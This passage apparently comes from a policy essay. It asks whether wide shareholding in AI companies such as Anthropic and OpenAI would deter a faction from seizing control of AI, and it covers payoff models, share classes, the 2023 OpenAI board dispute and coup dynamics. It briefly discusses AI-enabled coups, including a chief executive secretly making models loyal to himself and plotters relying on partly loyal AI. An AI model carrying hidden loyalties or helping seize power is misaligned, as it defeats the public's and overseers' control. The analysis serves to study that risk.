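A faction can also pay owners not to resist, without setting them against each other. Take a small owner with a stake of 11, like most people in the earlier example, where AI shares averaged 100 per person. Suppose that if owners like her resist, they have a 30 per cent chance of defeating the faction and getting their whole stakes back, and otherwise get nothing. Each owner who resists also loses the equivalent of 1 in money, time and risk, whether they win or lose.

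If an owner has a 0.3 chance of recovering her stake of 11 by resisting, and resisting costs her 1, her expected gain from resisting is 0.3 × 11 − 1, or 2.3. If the faction offers her 3 to stand aside and she trusts it to pay, she does better to accept, even though her stake is worth more, because she probably wouldn't recover it.

| What changes | Expected gain from resisting | What the offer of 3 is worth to her | What she does |
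|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 3 | Stands aside |
| Her stake is 14 | 3.2 | 3 | Resists |
| The chance of success is 40 per cent | 3.4 | 3 | Resists |
| She thinks the faction is as likely to cheat as to pay | 2.3 | 1.5 | Resists |
| Resisting costs her 4 | −0.7 | 3 | Stands aside, even for nothing |

Small changes are enough to make her resist, but the faction can offset some of them by raising its offer. In the earlier example, a seizure left 70 per person to divide. Paying 3 to each of the nine-tenths of people with small stakes would take less than 4 per cent of that total.

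Equal ownership makes buying off the owners much more expensive, though not as impossible as the earlier example suggested. If everyone held 100, the faction could not compensate them all in full out of the remaining 70, but it would only need to offer each owner more than resisting is worth. At a 30 per cent chance of success, resisting is worth 29 to each owner, so the faction could pay everyone 30 and keep 40. It would run out of money only if the owners' chance of success was above 71 per cent.

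A large stake also does little to protect owners who have no real means of resisting. If an owner had a stake of 100, resisting cost her 1, and the owners had a 2 per cent chance of success, she would gain only 1 on average by resisting. The faction could buy her off for slightly more than that. A safeguard that raised the chance of success to 30 per cent would raise her price to about 29 without giving her any more shares.

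Threatening owners may cost a faction less than paying them. The small owner stands aside without being paid once resisting would do her more than 3.3 in harm, and a faction could easily raise the harm above that by imprisoning a few protesters. With a stake of 100, she would resist until the harm passed 30. A larger stake therefore makes owners harder to frighten as well as harder to bribe, as long as they have a reasonable chance of winning.

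### Whether a faction can promise dividends

One objection is that owners should not accept a faction's promise to keep paying them dividends, because a faction that has put itself above the courts can break that promise at any time. If owners understand this, the promise will not win their support, and wide ownership will still deter a seizure of power.

The small owner needs less trust in the faction than the reply requires. She should accept a promise of 3 if she thinks the faction is more than about 77 per cent likely to pay, because 0.77 × 3 is slightly more than 2.3. If she puts the chance at one half, a promise of 5 is enough. The offer becomes absurd only when she trusts the faction very little. At a 10 per cent chance of payment, it would have to promise her more than 23, over twice what she originally owned, and a promise that large would make her more suspicious.

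The faction could pay an owner in cash before it acts, so that she need not trust it to pay later, but she could then take the money and resist anyway. Monthly payments reduce both risks while resistance is still possible, because she loses the next payment if she resists and the faction faces resistance again if it stops paying. The payments no longer protect her once the faction has replaced the guards and engineers who might have helped her, because she can't punish it for breaking the deal.

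The historical cases suggest that investors will trust rulers whom the law does not restrain. Chilean shares jumped before the generals had a clear economic policy or a constitution. Dube and colleagues report that companies always got their property back after a successful coup. Investors could judge the new rulers by what they believed, who had helped them take power and whom they still needed. Pinochet's officers wanted private companies to run the economy, so they had their own reasons to respect shareholders. In Guatemala, by contrast, United Fruit's shares recovered only when investors could expect a government that would return its property.

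A faction that controlled AI might also have reason to keep paying shareholders at first. It could need new investment to build data centres, and investors would hesitate if it had taken what earlier investors owned. That reason would disappear once the company could pay for its own growth, and according to selectorate theory, the payments would shrink as the faction needed fewer supporters. An owner who expected this to happen within a few years would have reason to count on dividends only until then, even if the faction had promised them for life.

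The stock market also weakens the reply, because an owner can sell. If other investors believe the faction, the price of her shares stays up, and she can sell immediately without believing the faction herself. Owners cannot all do this at once, since a rush to sell would push the price down. But those who trust the faction least would sell first, and they are the most likely to have resisted. The buyers would know who was in charge when they bought, and would lose money if anyone removed the faction.

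## How widely AI companies are owned and who holds the votes

A shareholder who distrusts a faction can sell her shares or keep them and vote. She needs only a buyer to sell, but her vote is useful only if the company's charter lets outside shareholders win. The charter that Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026 gives them very little chance of winning.

### What the public could buy

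Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* calls Anthropic's IPO the first listing of a frontier AI lab. But SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had already listed in June. OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, so most people still cannot buy its shares directly.

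Anthropic's public offering, the largest share sale in history, sold only about 8.5 per cent of the company. This estimate assumes about 13.3 billion shares in total, because *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors, which is at most 225 million shares, or 1.7 per cent of the company.

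Ownership will probably spread further in 2027. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most shareholders from before the listing agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and that founders and holders of more than 0.5 per cent agreed to wait up to a year. About 3.6 billion shares can be sold sooner, and staff could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy the shares.

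Deterrence inside the company could weaken when staff sell their shares, because an engineer who has sold hers can no longer lose them but may still have access to the models.

For now, the income right is almost entirely the chance to sell at a higher price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) tells readers to expect no dividends. A faction that seized the company would therefore not have to keep paying dividends to avoid suspicion, and owners would have only the share price as a warning sign. That signal is noisy because the price can fall sharply without a seizure. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

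### Five kinds of Anthropic share

Anthropic separates shareholders' financial stakes from their votes more thoroughly than Bostrom's imaginary company with three classes of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, describes five classes. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

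| Class | Main holders | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, investment funds, staff and founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9 per cent of general votes in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders formed | None | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
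| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. The shares in Anthropic's own public benefit fund are also Class N, so the fund has no general votes.

#### How one share outvotes billions

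Unlike an ordinary supervoting share, which carries a fixed number of votes, such as ten, the Class F share carries however many votes it needs to make up 50.1 per cent of the total vote. If 7.5 billion Class A shares can vote, the Class F share carries about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another 2.5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 10.04 billion, so the founders keep their majority.

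The seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the 50.1 per cent. A simple majority is normally enough, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three of the others to agree with him. Some decisions require a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Public shareholders could decide an ordinary question only then. Seven founders always produce a majority if they all vote yes or no, so a deadlock would require an abstention, a departure that left an even number of founders, or a choice between more than two options.

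The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding after the listing at about 240 million shares, which is 3.2 per cent of Class A and 1.6 per cent of the company's votes. If all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent of the general votes, while owning about 13 per cent of the company. All the other Class A holders together own about 44 per cent of the company and have about 39 per cent of the general votes. Class N holders own roughly the same share of the company as these other Class A holders but have no general votes.

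#### How founder control ends

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a founder could give away as much as 98 per cent of their shares and keep their say over Class F. If all seven did so, they would together own about a quarter of one per cent of the company and keep 50.1 per cent of the general votes.

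Control ends after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus, Anthropic then waits a further 450 days before buying back the Class F share for nothing. The whole transition would take about a year and a half. While three founders remain, two of them could presumably direct the share, so control could become more concentrated before it ends.

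According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year. This makes a hostile takeover slower, but it would also slow shareholders trying to remove directors allied with a faction.

#### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Four of its five trustee seats were filled in October. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust does not manage the company, but the directors it elects are a majority of the board, so they could dismiss the chief executive.

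If the founders' Class F share ceased to exist, public shareholders would gain control of three board seats, and the trust would keep the other four, a majority.

Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", apparently because the trust's designers thought that people with money in the company might be too easily tempted by profit. The deterrence argument assumes nearly the opposite, that people guard an institution because they own part of it. If the designers were right, wide ownership is a poor substitute for such a trust, though the two could work together.

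Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the trust if employees support them. This would give ordinary staff real influence in a dispute through Class E shares, which have no monetary value. He also thinks the trust is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

### How most of the owners can have few of the votes

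Other technology companies keep founders in control with shares that carry a fixed number of votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's part of the vote is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If one owner's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, that owner has a majority of the votes once he owns more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 per cent. The other owners can therefore hold over 90 per cent of the company and still be outvoted.

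Mark Zuckerberg's shares with ten votes each make up about 13.5 per cent of Meta, which gives him 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.865), or 61 per cent, of the votes. Shares he sells lose their extra votes, so selling a third of them would leave him just below half. That gives him a reason to keep much of his fortune in Meta. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can give away nearly all their wealth without reducing Class F's power.

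Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ten-vote shares for insiders, one-vote shares and shares without votes. It can pay staff or buy companies with the non-voting shares without reducing the founders' control.

OpenAI has no founder with a majority. When it restructured in October 2025, it gave the non-profit OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the foundation did but could not appoint directors.

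| Company and holder | Approximate part of the company's value | Control | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: seven founders | 13% | 50.1% of general votes through Class F, about 61% with their own shares | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6% | No general votes | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Google | 13.4% | No general votes | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: foundation | 26% | Appoints the directors | October 2025 |
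| OpenAI: Microsoft | 27% | Does not appoint the board | October 2025 |
| OpenAI: staff and other investors | 47% | Do not appoint the board | October 2025 |
| SpaceX: Elon Musk | 42% | About 79% of votes | Before the xAI merger and the 2026 listing |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | 13% | About 61% of votes | 2025 |
| Alphabet: Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly a tenth | Just over half of votes | 2025 |

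The older rows are useful only for the general pattern, since new investors have presumably diluted the OpenAI percentages, and the merger and listing changed SpaceX's ownership. In all five companies, though, outside investors held most of the value but could not elect a majority of the board against the wishes of the people in control.

Investors seem willing to accept this. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on companies that went public in 2025. Of the 31 technology companies, 15 had more than one class of shares. So did 41 per cent of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

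Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Weak shareholder control may not be the reason, since founders of the most promising companies can demand more control when investors are eager to buy anyway. Still, an investor who cares only about returns has little reason to insist on voting rights.

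### The partners have other means

Amazon and Google have no general votes in Anthropic, but they may be better able to resist a seizure than anyone who bought shares in the listing. At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Both also supply Anthropic with computing. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $121.3 billion with Google through 2033.

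About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A faction inside Anthropic would therefore depend on companies that could interrupt its computing, its sales or both, regardless of how many votes those companies hold.

Amazon and Google resemble the well-connected local investors in Bostrom's argument, and they control machines that a faction would need. But both also sell AI models that compete with Claude, so they might welcome an excuse to weaken Anthropic, or they might bargain with a faction for better terms. A faction in the White House could also pressure them directly.

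Their stakes may grow. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in the company to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all into shares. It cannot currently do so, because it can convert notes only while it owns no more than 12 per cent. Full conversion would give Amazon more to lose but no general votes.

### The households behind the shares

The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58 per cent of American families owned shares either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21 per cent owned any directly. The Federal Reserve's separate estimates of wealth distribution show that the poorer half of households own about 1 per cent of household-owned shares.

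Suppose Americans owned all of Anthropic's Class A shares except the founders', in the same pattern as they own shares in general. At $83 each, those 5.8 billion shares are worth about $480 billion. The poorer half of the country's roughly 130 million households would hold an average of $74 each. The richest 1 per cent, who own 54 per cent of listed shares on the figure Bostrom uses, would hold an average of about $200,000 each.

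Hardly any family would take a risk to protect $74, so counting shareholders greatly overstates how many people have a reason to act. A household with $200,000 at stake might pay a lawyer, but it probably also has enough other wealth to live comfortably after losing that money.

If the three largest asset managers eventually cast a quarter of Anthropic's Class A votes, roughly as they do at other large American companies, they would have about 12.5 per cent of the general votes. They could influence the outcome if the founders were deadlocked, but not if four founders agreed.

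Public pension funds buy shares in most large listed companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and some of these funds are partly accountable to their members. At CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, members elect six of the 13 people on the board. Members, including retirees, can therefore help choose who oversees the fund's shareholder votes, which customers of an ordinary index fund cannot do.

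### Which governments own AI shares for their voters

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the clearest case of a state investor that answers to an electorate. Parliament sets the fund's framework, and the fund publishes its holdings and votes. It owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on average. A 1.5 per cent holding of Anthropic's Class A shares would be worth about $9.3 billion, or nearly $1,700 for each Norwegian, and would carry about 0.75 per cent of the general votes. Norwegians would have a much larger financial stake in the company than poorer Americans, but almost as little influence over it.

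GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Singapore holds elections, but the same party has governed since independence, and GIC does not publish the total it manages. Singapore's voters have fewer opportunities than Norway's to judge how GIC uses its shares.

Qatar's and Abu Dhabi's state funds have also invested in frontier AI companies. Citizens there cannot vote their rulers out, so whether the funds hold these shares for the public depends on the rulers' goodwill. Such owners might still resist an American seizure, as Bostrom hopes, but that would not give Qatari or Emirati citizens a say over AI.

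The size of many such stakes is hard to check. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's prospectus did not name investors with less than 5 per cent unless they were selling shares. At the offer price, 5 per cent of the company was worth about $55 billion, so a foreign government could have owned $50 billion of Anthropic without being named there.

### Founder control as protection

One argument for founder control is that it prevents a faction from buying control of the company. If Class A shares carried all the general votes, a buyer would need about 3.75 billion of them for a majority. They would cost $311 billion at the offer price, and the buying itself would push the price up. Few buyers could afford that, but a large technology company or a group of wealthy states might. Because of the Class F share, nobody can buy a majority of the general votes on the stock market.

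Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that the arrangement could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or a tender offer (a public bid for the shares), or to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Founders may also be able to delay a profitable model until they have tested it, even if the share price falls. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

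This protection is valuable against investors who want profits sooner, but it is less clear that the founders need it to have a voice. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* argues that they would have had only limited influence without it. However, their own Class A shares would give them about 22 per cent of the votes in a company whose two largest investors have none. That would fall to about 4.5 per cent if they gave away 80 per cent of their shares, and Class F lets them do so while keeping control.

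### Founder control as the danger

The same share protects the founders if they are the ones trying to seize control of AI. Public shareholders could discover that four founders were attempting this, agree unanimously to stop them, and still lose a general vote. In the filing, Anthropic warns Class A buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

An outsider who wants to control the company also has fewer people to win over. He can threaten or persuade four people whose names are public, even though he cannot buy 3.75 billion votes. Class F therefore protects the company well against a rich buyer but much less well against a president who can investigate its founders, withhold contracts or appeal to their patriotism. To control the board as well, he would have to influence the trustees or the directors they elected.

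The trust makes Anthropic less dependent on its founders than Meta is on Zuckerberg. But the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent committees. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The company does have a separate safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two outside directors.

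Giving away shares could also make founders less afraid of a failed seizure. A stake of 240 million shares is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a founder would gain the equivalent of $180 billion from a successful seizure and lose his $20 billion in a failed one, he would hold back unless his chance of success exceeded one in ten. After giving away 80 per cent of his shares, he would have $4 billion to lose, and a chance of about one in 45 would be enough. Someone who gives away $16 billion may not care much about money, so the calculation could be badly wrong about him.

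### What would make the deterrence claim stronger

Adding more shareholders would not end the founders' majority of the votes. If Amazon, Google and the other partners sold every Class N share to the public, those shares would become Class A, and voting shareholders other than the founders would own nearly nine-tenths of the company. But the Class F share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the general votes, and the founders' own holdings would bring their total to about 56 per cent.

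The claim would be much stronger if outside owners could replace a majority of the board in one meeting. To allow that, Anthropic would have to end founder control, reduce the trust's role and elect every director yearly. These changes would also remove protections against a hostile buyer, so a charter could limit how many votes any one buyer may cast to compensate. When OpenAI goes public, it will have to decide whether its public shares carry votes and whether the foundation keeps its power to appoint directors.

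Ordinary households would have more reason to resist a seizure if they owned larger stakes. If a poorer family held $7,400 of Anthropic shares instead of $74, a seizure would be a serious loss for them, even though their vote would still be tiny. If households held the extra shares through funds, their larger stakes would do more to deter a seizure where savers could tell the fund manager how to vote.

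The claim that wide ownership deters a small group from seizing control of AI would be weaker if the next AI companies to list sold only non-voting shares, or if Anthropic's founders gave away most of their wealth while keeping their Class F shares. It would also be weaker if Anthropic moved its computing from Amazon's and Google's data centres to its own, because it would then depend less on two of the few shareholders that could interrupt its work without winning a vote.

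## Whether scattered owners can act together in time

Anthropic's public shareholders would lose a general vote to the founders even if they all voted together. At a company that gave the public a majority, millions of people would still have to notice a seizure, agree on a response and carry it out before the faction had finished. Each would also have to decide whether their own effort was worthwhile.

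### Why a small owner leaves it to others

Each owner would rather leave it to others to resist a seizure of control, a problem the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that small groups act in their shared interest more easily than large ones, because one member may gain enough to do the work alone.

If the public owned 5 per cent of the large AI companies, its stake would be worth about $800 billion, or $2,350 per American. Suppose one person's effort has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether a seizure fails. Her expected gain from acting is about a quarter of a cent, which is less than the cost of mailing a letter. If twenty funds held the public's stake instead, each would have $40 billion to lose. A fund with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being decisive would expect to gain $400 million, so it could sensibly spend $100 million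 on lawyers.

Spreading ownership therefore gives more people a motive to resist but weakens each person's reason to act. If the number of equal owners rises tenfold, each stake shrinks to a tenth. If each owner's chance of changing the outcome also shrinks to a tenth, their expected gain from acting falls to a hundredth.

Millions of people vote in national elections, although the same arithmetic predicts that hardly anyone will. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) notes that people may defend democracy because they believe in its rules, as well as because they expect to be poorer under a dictator. Owning shares could strengthen that belief if it makes people care about how a company or country is run. But this would be an effect on their values, so a larger payout would not necessarily increase it.

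Olson's remedy was to reward only those who take part. Under American securities law, people who report fraud already receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what regulators collect in large cases. An engineer who could earn $5 million by exposing a plot would have a much stronger financial reason to speak than her $2,350 stake gives her. But she would have to trust the government to pay, and she could not do so if the head of government belonged to the faction.

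### Funds that act for their savers

A pension fund or asset manager can overcome the problem by acting for many small owners at once, but it may have more to lose by resisting than by giving in, even though its savers have $40 billion at stake. A manager charging 0.05 per cent a year collects $20 million annually from that holding. If resisting has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving that income, it is worth $200,000 a year to the manager. A hostile government could cost the manager much more than that by investigating the rest of its business.

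A faction could also threaten or reward twenty fund managers much more easily than 340 million people. The fewer funds it takes to block a seizure, the more of them the faction has to win over, as with the countries that would hold keys to the data centres. Funds are therefore most useful when a few of them can block a seizure without the others, and when they answer to different people in different countries.

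### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Even owners who are willing to act may disagree about when to do so. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens.

Suppose a ruler faces two groups and falls only if both challenge him. Each group loses 1 if it challenges him and 5 if he confiscates its property. If he takes from the first group alone, the second would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing that year. It may still help if it expects the first group to help in return when it is the victim. If both groups will challenge him whenever he takes from either, he has no reason to try.

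Joint resistance works only if both groups recognise the same acts as violations. If one group thinks that making a company share its technology is theft and the other thinks it is sensible regulation, the second group won't resist. The ruler in the divide-and-rule model has to offer one group a bribe, but here he doesn't need to because the groups already disagree.

Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, argue that people's interests differ so much that they will almost never reach such agreement spontaneously. They need focal points, which are rules so widely known that each person expects everyone else to react when a ruler breaks them. Property rights can serve as a focal point. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that the framers of the American constitution designed its clause on taking property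 partly for this purpose. The property it protected included slaves, so people can coordinate on an unjust rule.

A shareholder's rights would be a clear signal in some seizures and useless in others:

- If a faction cancels the public's shares, every owner loses on the same day and knows that the others have too.
- If a government buys the company at a fair price and then keeps its AI systems for the president's use, it has respected the shareholders' property.
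- If a chief executive stops directors from inspecting the strongest model and cites security, some owners will call it prudent and others will call it a plot.
- If he gives the company's models a secret loyalty to himself, there is nothing for owners to see.

Shareholder rights thus coordinate people against confiscation better than against capture.

Fearon's model shows how much harder it is for people to coordinate when they cannot see how others are treated. A ruler divides money among many citizens, who can remove him if enough of them protest. If everyone sees the whole division, they can agree to protest when he keeps too much. But if each citizen sees only her own payment, and small protests are invisible, the citizens get nothing in any stable outcome. Nobody has a reason to protest first, because one protester changes nothing and the others may never hear of her.

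Fearon's solution is to hold regular elections on known dates. If a ruler cancels an election that everyone expected, each citizen knows that all the others have noticed. A company could use dates in the same way by having an outside auditor publish a statement, on the first working day of every month, about who could command its strongest models. All the owners would be alerted at once if the statement didn't appear, but they would be wrongly reassured if it was false.

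Owners also need someone to tell them what the signal means. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together, for example by refusing to deal with the wrongdoer, if an institution tells them clearly which acts deserve punishment. A court can do this for shareholders in ordinary times. If the faction controlled the courts, owners would need another body whose judgment they had already agreed to accept, such as a trust or a panel of retired judges.

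### The first hours of a seizure

Military coups show how quickly people decide whom to obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup differs from both a battle and an election because officers want to avoid fighting one another and to finish on the winning side. Each one therefore tries to guess what the rest will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers can hardly tell during a coup whether it will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

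Suppose ten commanders have equal forces. One starts a coup, and the other nine oppose it, but each will resist only if he expects at least five others to do so. If the nine know one another's views, they all resist and the coup fails. But if the plotter convinces each of them that most of the others have joined him, they all give in and the coup succeeds, even though he commands only a tenth of the army.

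Plotters therefore seize radio and television stations early. Singh told WNYC Studios that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", and he considers Turkey's 2016 coup attempt a textbook failure. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, describes another of Singh's examples in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each officer sees that nobody objects and concludes that the announcement must be true.

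Shareholders command no troops, so their actions in the first hours matter mainly by influencing the guards, engineers and officers who are deciding whether to obey. If several large funds publicly refused within an hour to recognise the new leaders, an engineer would know that she was not alone in opposing them, but she might take the funds' silence for consent if they spent two days consulting lawyers. She might get no warning from share prices either, since a stock exchange may stay closed for days after a coup, as Santiago's did in 1973.

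Plotters have sometimes failed after seizing power because people refused to work for them. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the military handed power back to a more democratic government. Owners could contribute to this slow resistance by refusing to invest. The resistance would weaken once AI could do the work of the people who refused. Not all of the AI would have to be loyal to the plotters, and Davidson suggests that 10 per cent would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

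### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known case of owners acting together at an AI company took less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Fortune (2023)). OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company, so neither the staff nor Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could vote the directors out.

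Over the weekend, Mira Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, and other senior executives pressed the directors to reinstate Altman and then resign. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research team.

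On Monday 20 November, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. More than 500 of the 770 staff signed at first. By the end of the day 747, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he deeply regretted it. The other three directors still refused to give way.

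Many OpenAI staff were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and the investors had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned, while South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead with the deal because it expected him to return.

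Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board.

#### Why the staff took Altman's side

Money is the most obvious explanation, since the staff could expect to lose a large share sale within weeks. Investors had the same interest, and Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. But almost everybody signed, including people who must have had few shares to sell, so differences in wealth cannot explain much about who signed.

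The staff may also have believed they were saving the company. The board had removed a popular leader without giving a reason the staff could assess, and a mass departure would have ended their work. Murati wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board had wanted to make OpenAI stronger and better able to achieve its mission, so both sides claimed to be protecting the company (Fortune (2023)).

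Toner later offered a less flattering explanation in *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*, saying that people had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what might happen to them. She was on the losing side, but Wccftech, relaying a Business Insider report, also says that some employees felt pressure to sign. That pressure would have grown through Monday as the number of signatures rose from 500 to 747, because the number of people who hadn't signed fell from 270 to 23 and each of them became easier to notice.

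The employees also risked fairly little by making the threat. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured jobs for everyone (Gulf News), and the head of Salesforce offered to match the pay of anyone who left. According to a report relayed by Wccftech, most of the staff did not want to work for Microsoft and the threat was a bluff. The threat worked because the board could not safely assume it was a bluff.

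Employees could have had all of these motives at once. The order in which they signed would be better evidence of their motives than the final number of signatures. If employees with the most valuable shares signed first, money probably mattered. If Altman's closest colleagues signed first and everyone else followed within hours, loyalty would better explain the early signatures, and fear of standing out the later ones.

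#### What the dispute says about deterrence

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the staff showed that people with shares and scarce skills can agree on a demand within days and win, without a shareholder vote. But they used that power against the board, which was supposed to check the chief executive. This was not a capture, because Altman had not seized anything and the staff were free to resign. Still, a chief executive who did want to seize control would be much harder to remove if his employees would quit over his dismissal.

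The staff also had advantages that the public would lack. There were only 770 of them, and they worked together. They all learned at the same time, from the board's announcement, that something had happened, but the public would get no such announcement of a secret seizure. The staff could also agree on a simple demand because they wanted one man back.

### How long each remedy takes

The times below are rough estimates for a large American company, assuming nothing goes badly wrong. Only the figure for mass resignation draws on the OpenAI case.

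| What owners could do | Realistic time | Main weakness against a faction |
|---|---|---|
| Sell their shares | Seconds, or up to 180 days for staff who have agreed to wait | Someone else buys the shares, and the faction stays in place |
| Threaten to resign together | Two to five days | Works only for staff whom the company still needs |
| Get an emergency court order | A few days to several weeks | Requires evidence, and somebody to enforce the order |
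| Win a full lawsuit | One year to several years | The faction may control the company, or the courts, by then |
| Vote at a special meeting | One to three months, if the charter lets owners call one | Founders with supervoting shares can win the vote |
| Vote at annual meetings | Up to a year, or over a year if directors serve staggered terms | The same, and the faction might cancel the meeting |
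| Press legislators to act | Days for a public warning, months or years for a law | Depends on officials outside the faction |

Owners succeed only if they discover the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out before the faction can make it irreversible. Suppose the faction needs 60 days. If owners discover the plan on day 10 and agree in five days, a court order that takes two weeks arrives on day 29, but a special meeting that takes two months would be too late. If they discover the plan on day 50 and again agree in five days, the court order arrives too late, on day 69, and only a threat of resignation, which takes four days, could still work.

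In this example, discovering the plan 40 days sooner helps more than making every court a fifth faster. Even with faster courts, the owners who found out on day 50 would be too late to get an order. Auditors and employees who report wrongdoing therefore matter more than the number of shareholders. Slow remedies are useful against a plot that takes months to prepare if somebody exposes it early. Even OpenAI's staff would have been too slow to stop soldiers from occupying a data centre over a weekend.

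Owners can save time by agreeing on a response in advance. A computing contract could require Amazon or Google to suspend service automatically if the auditor's monthly statement did not appear. Shareholders would then not spend days arguing about whether to act, and the response would not depend on one small owner thinking her effort worthwhile. But an auditor's mistake could shut down a lawful company, and a president could order the cloud provider to keep the machines running.

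### What would show that owners could act in time

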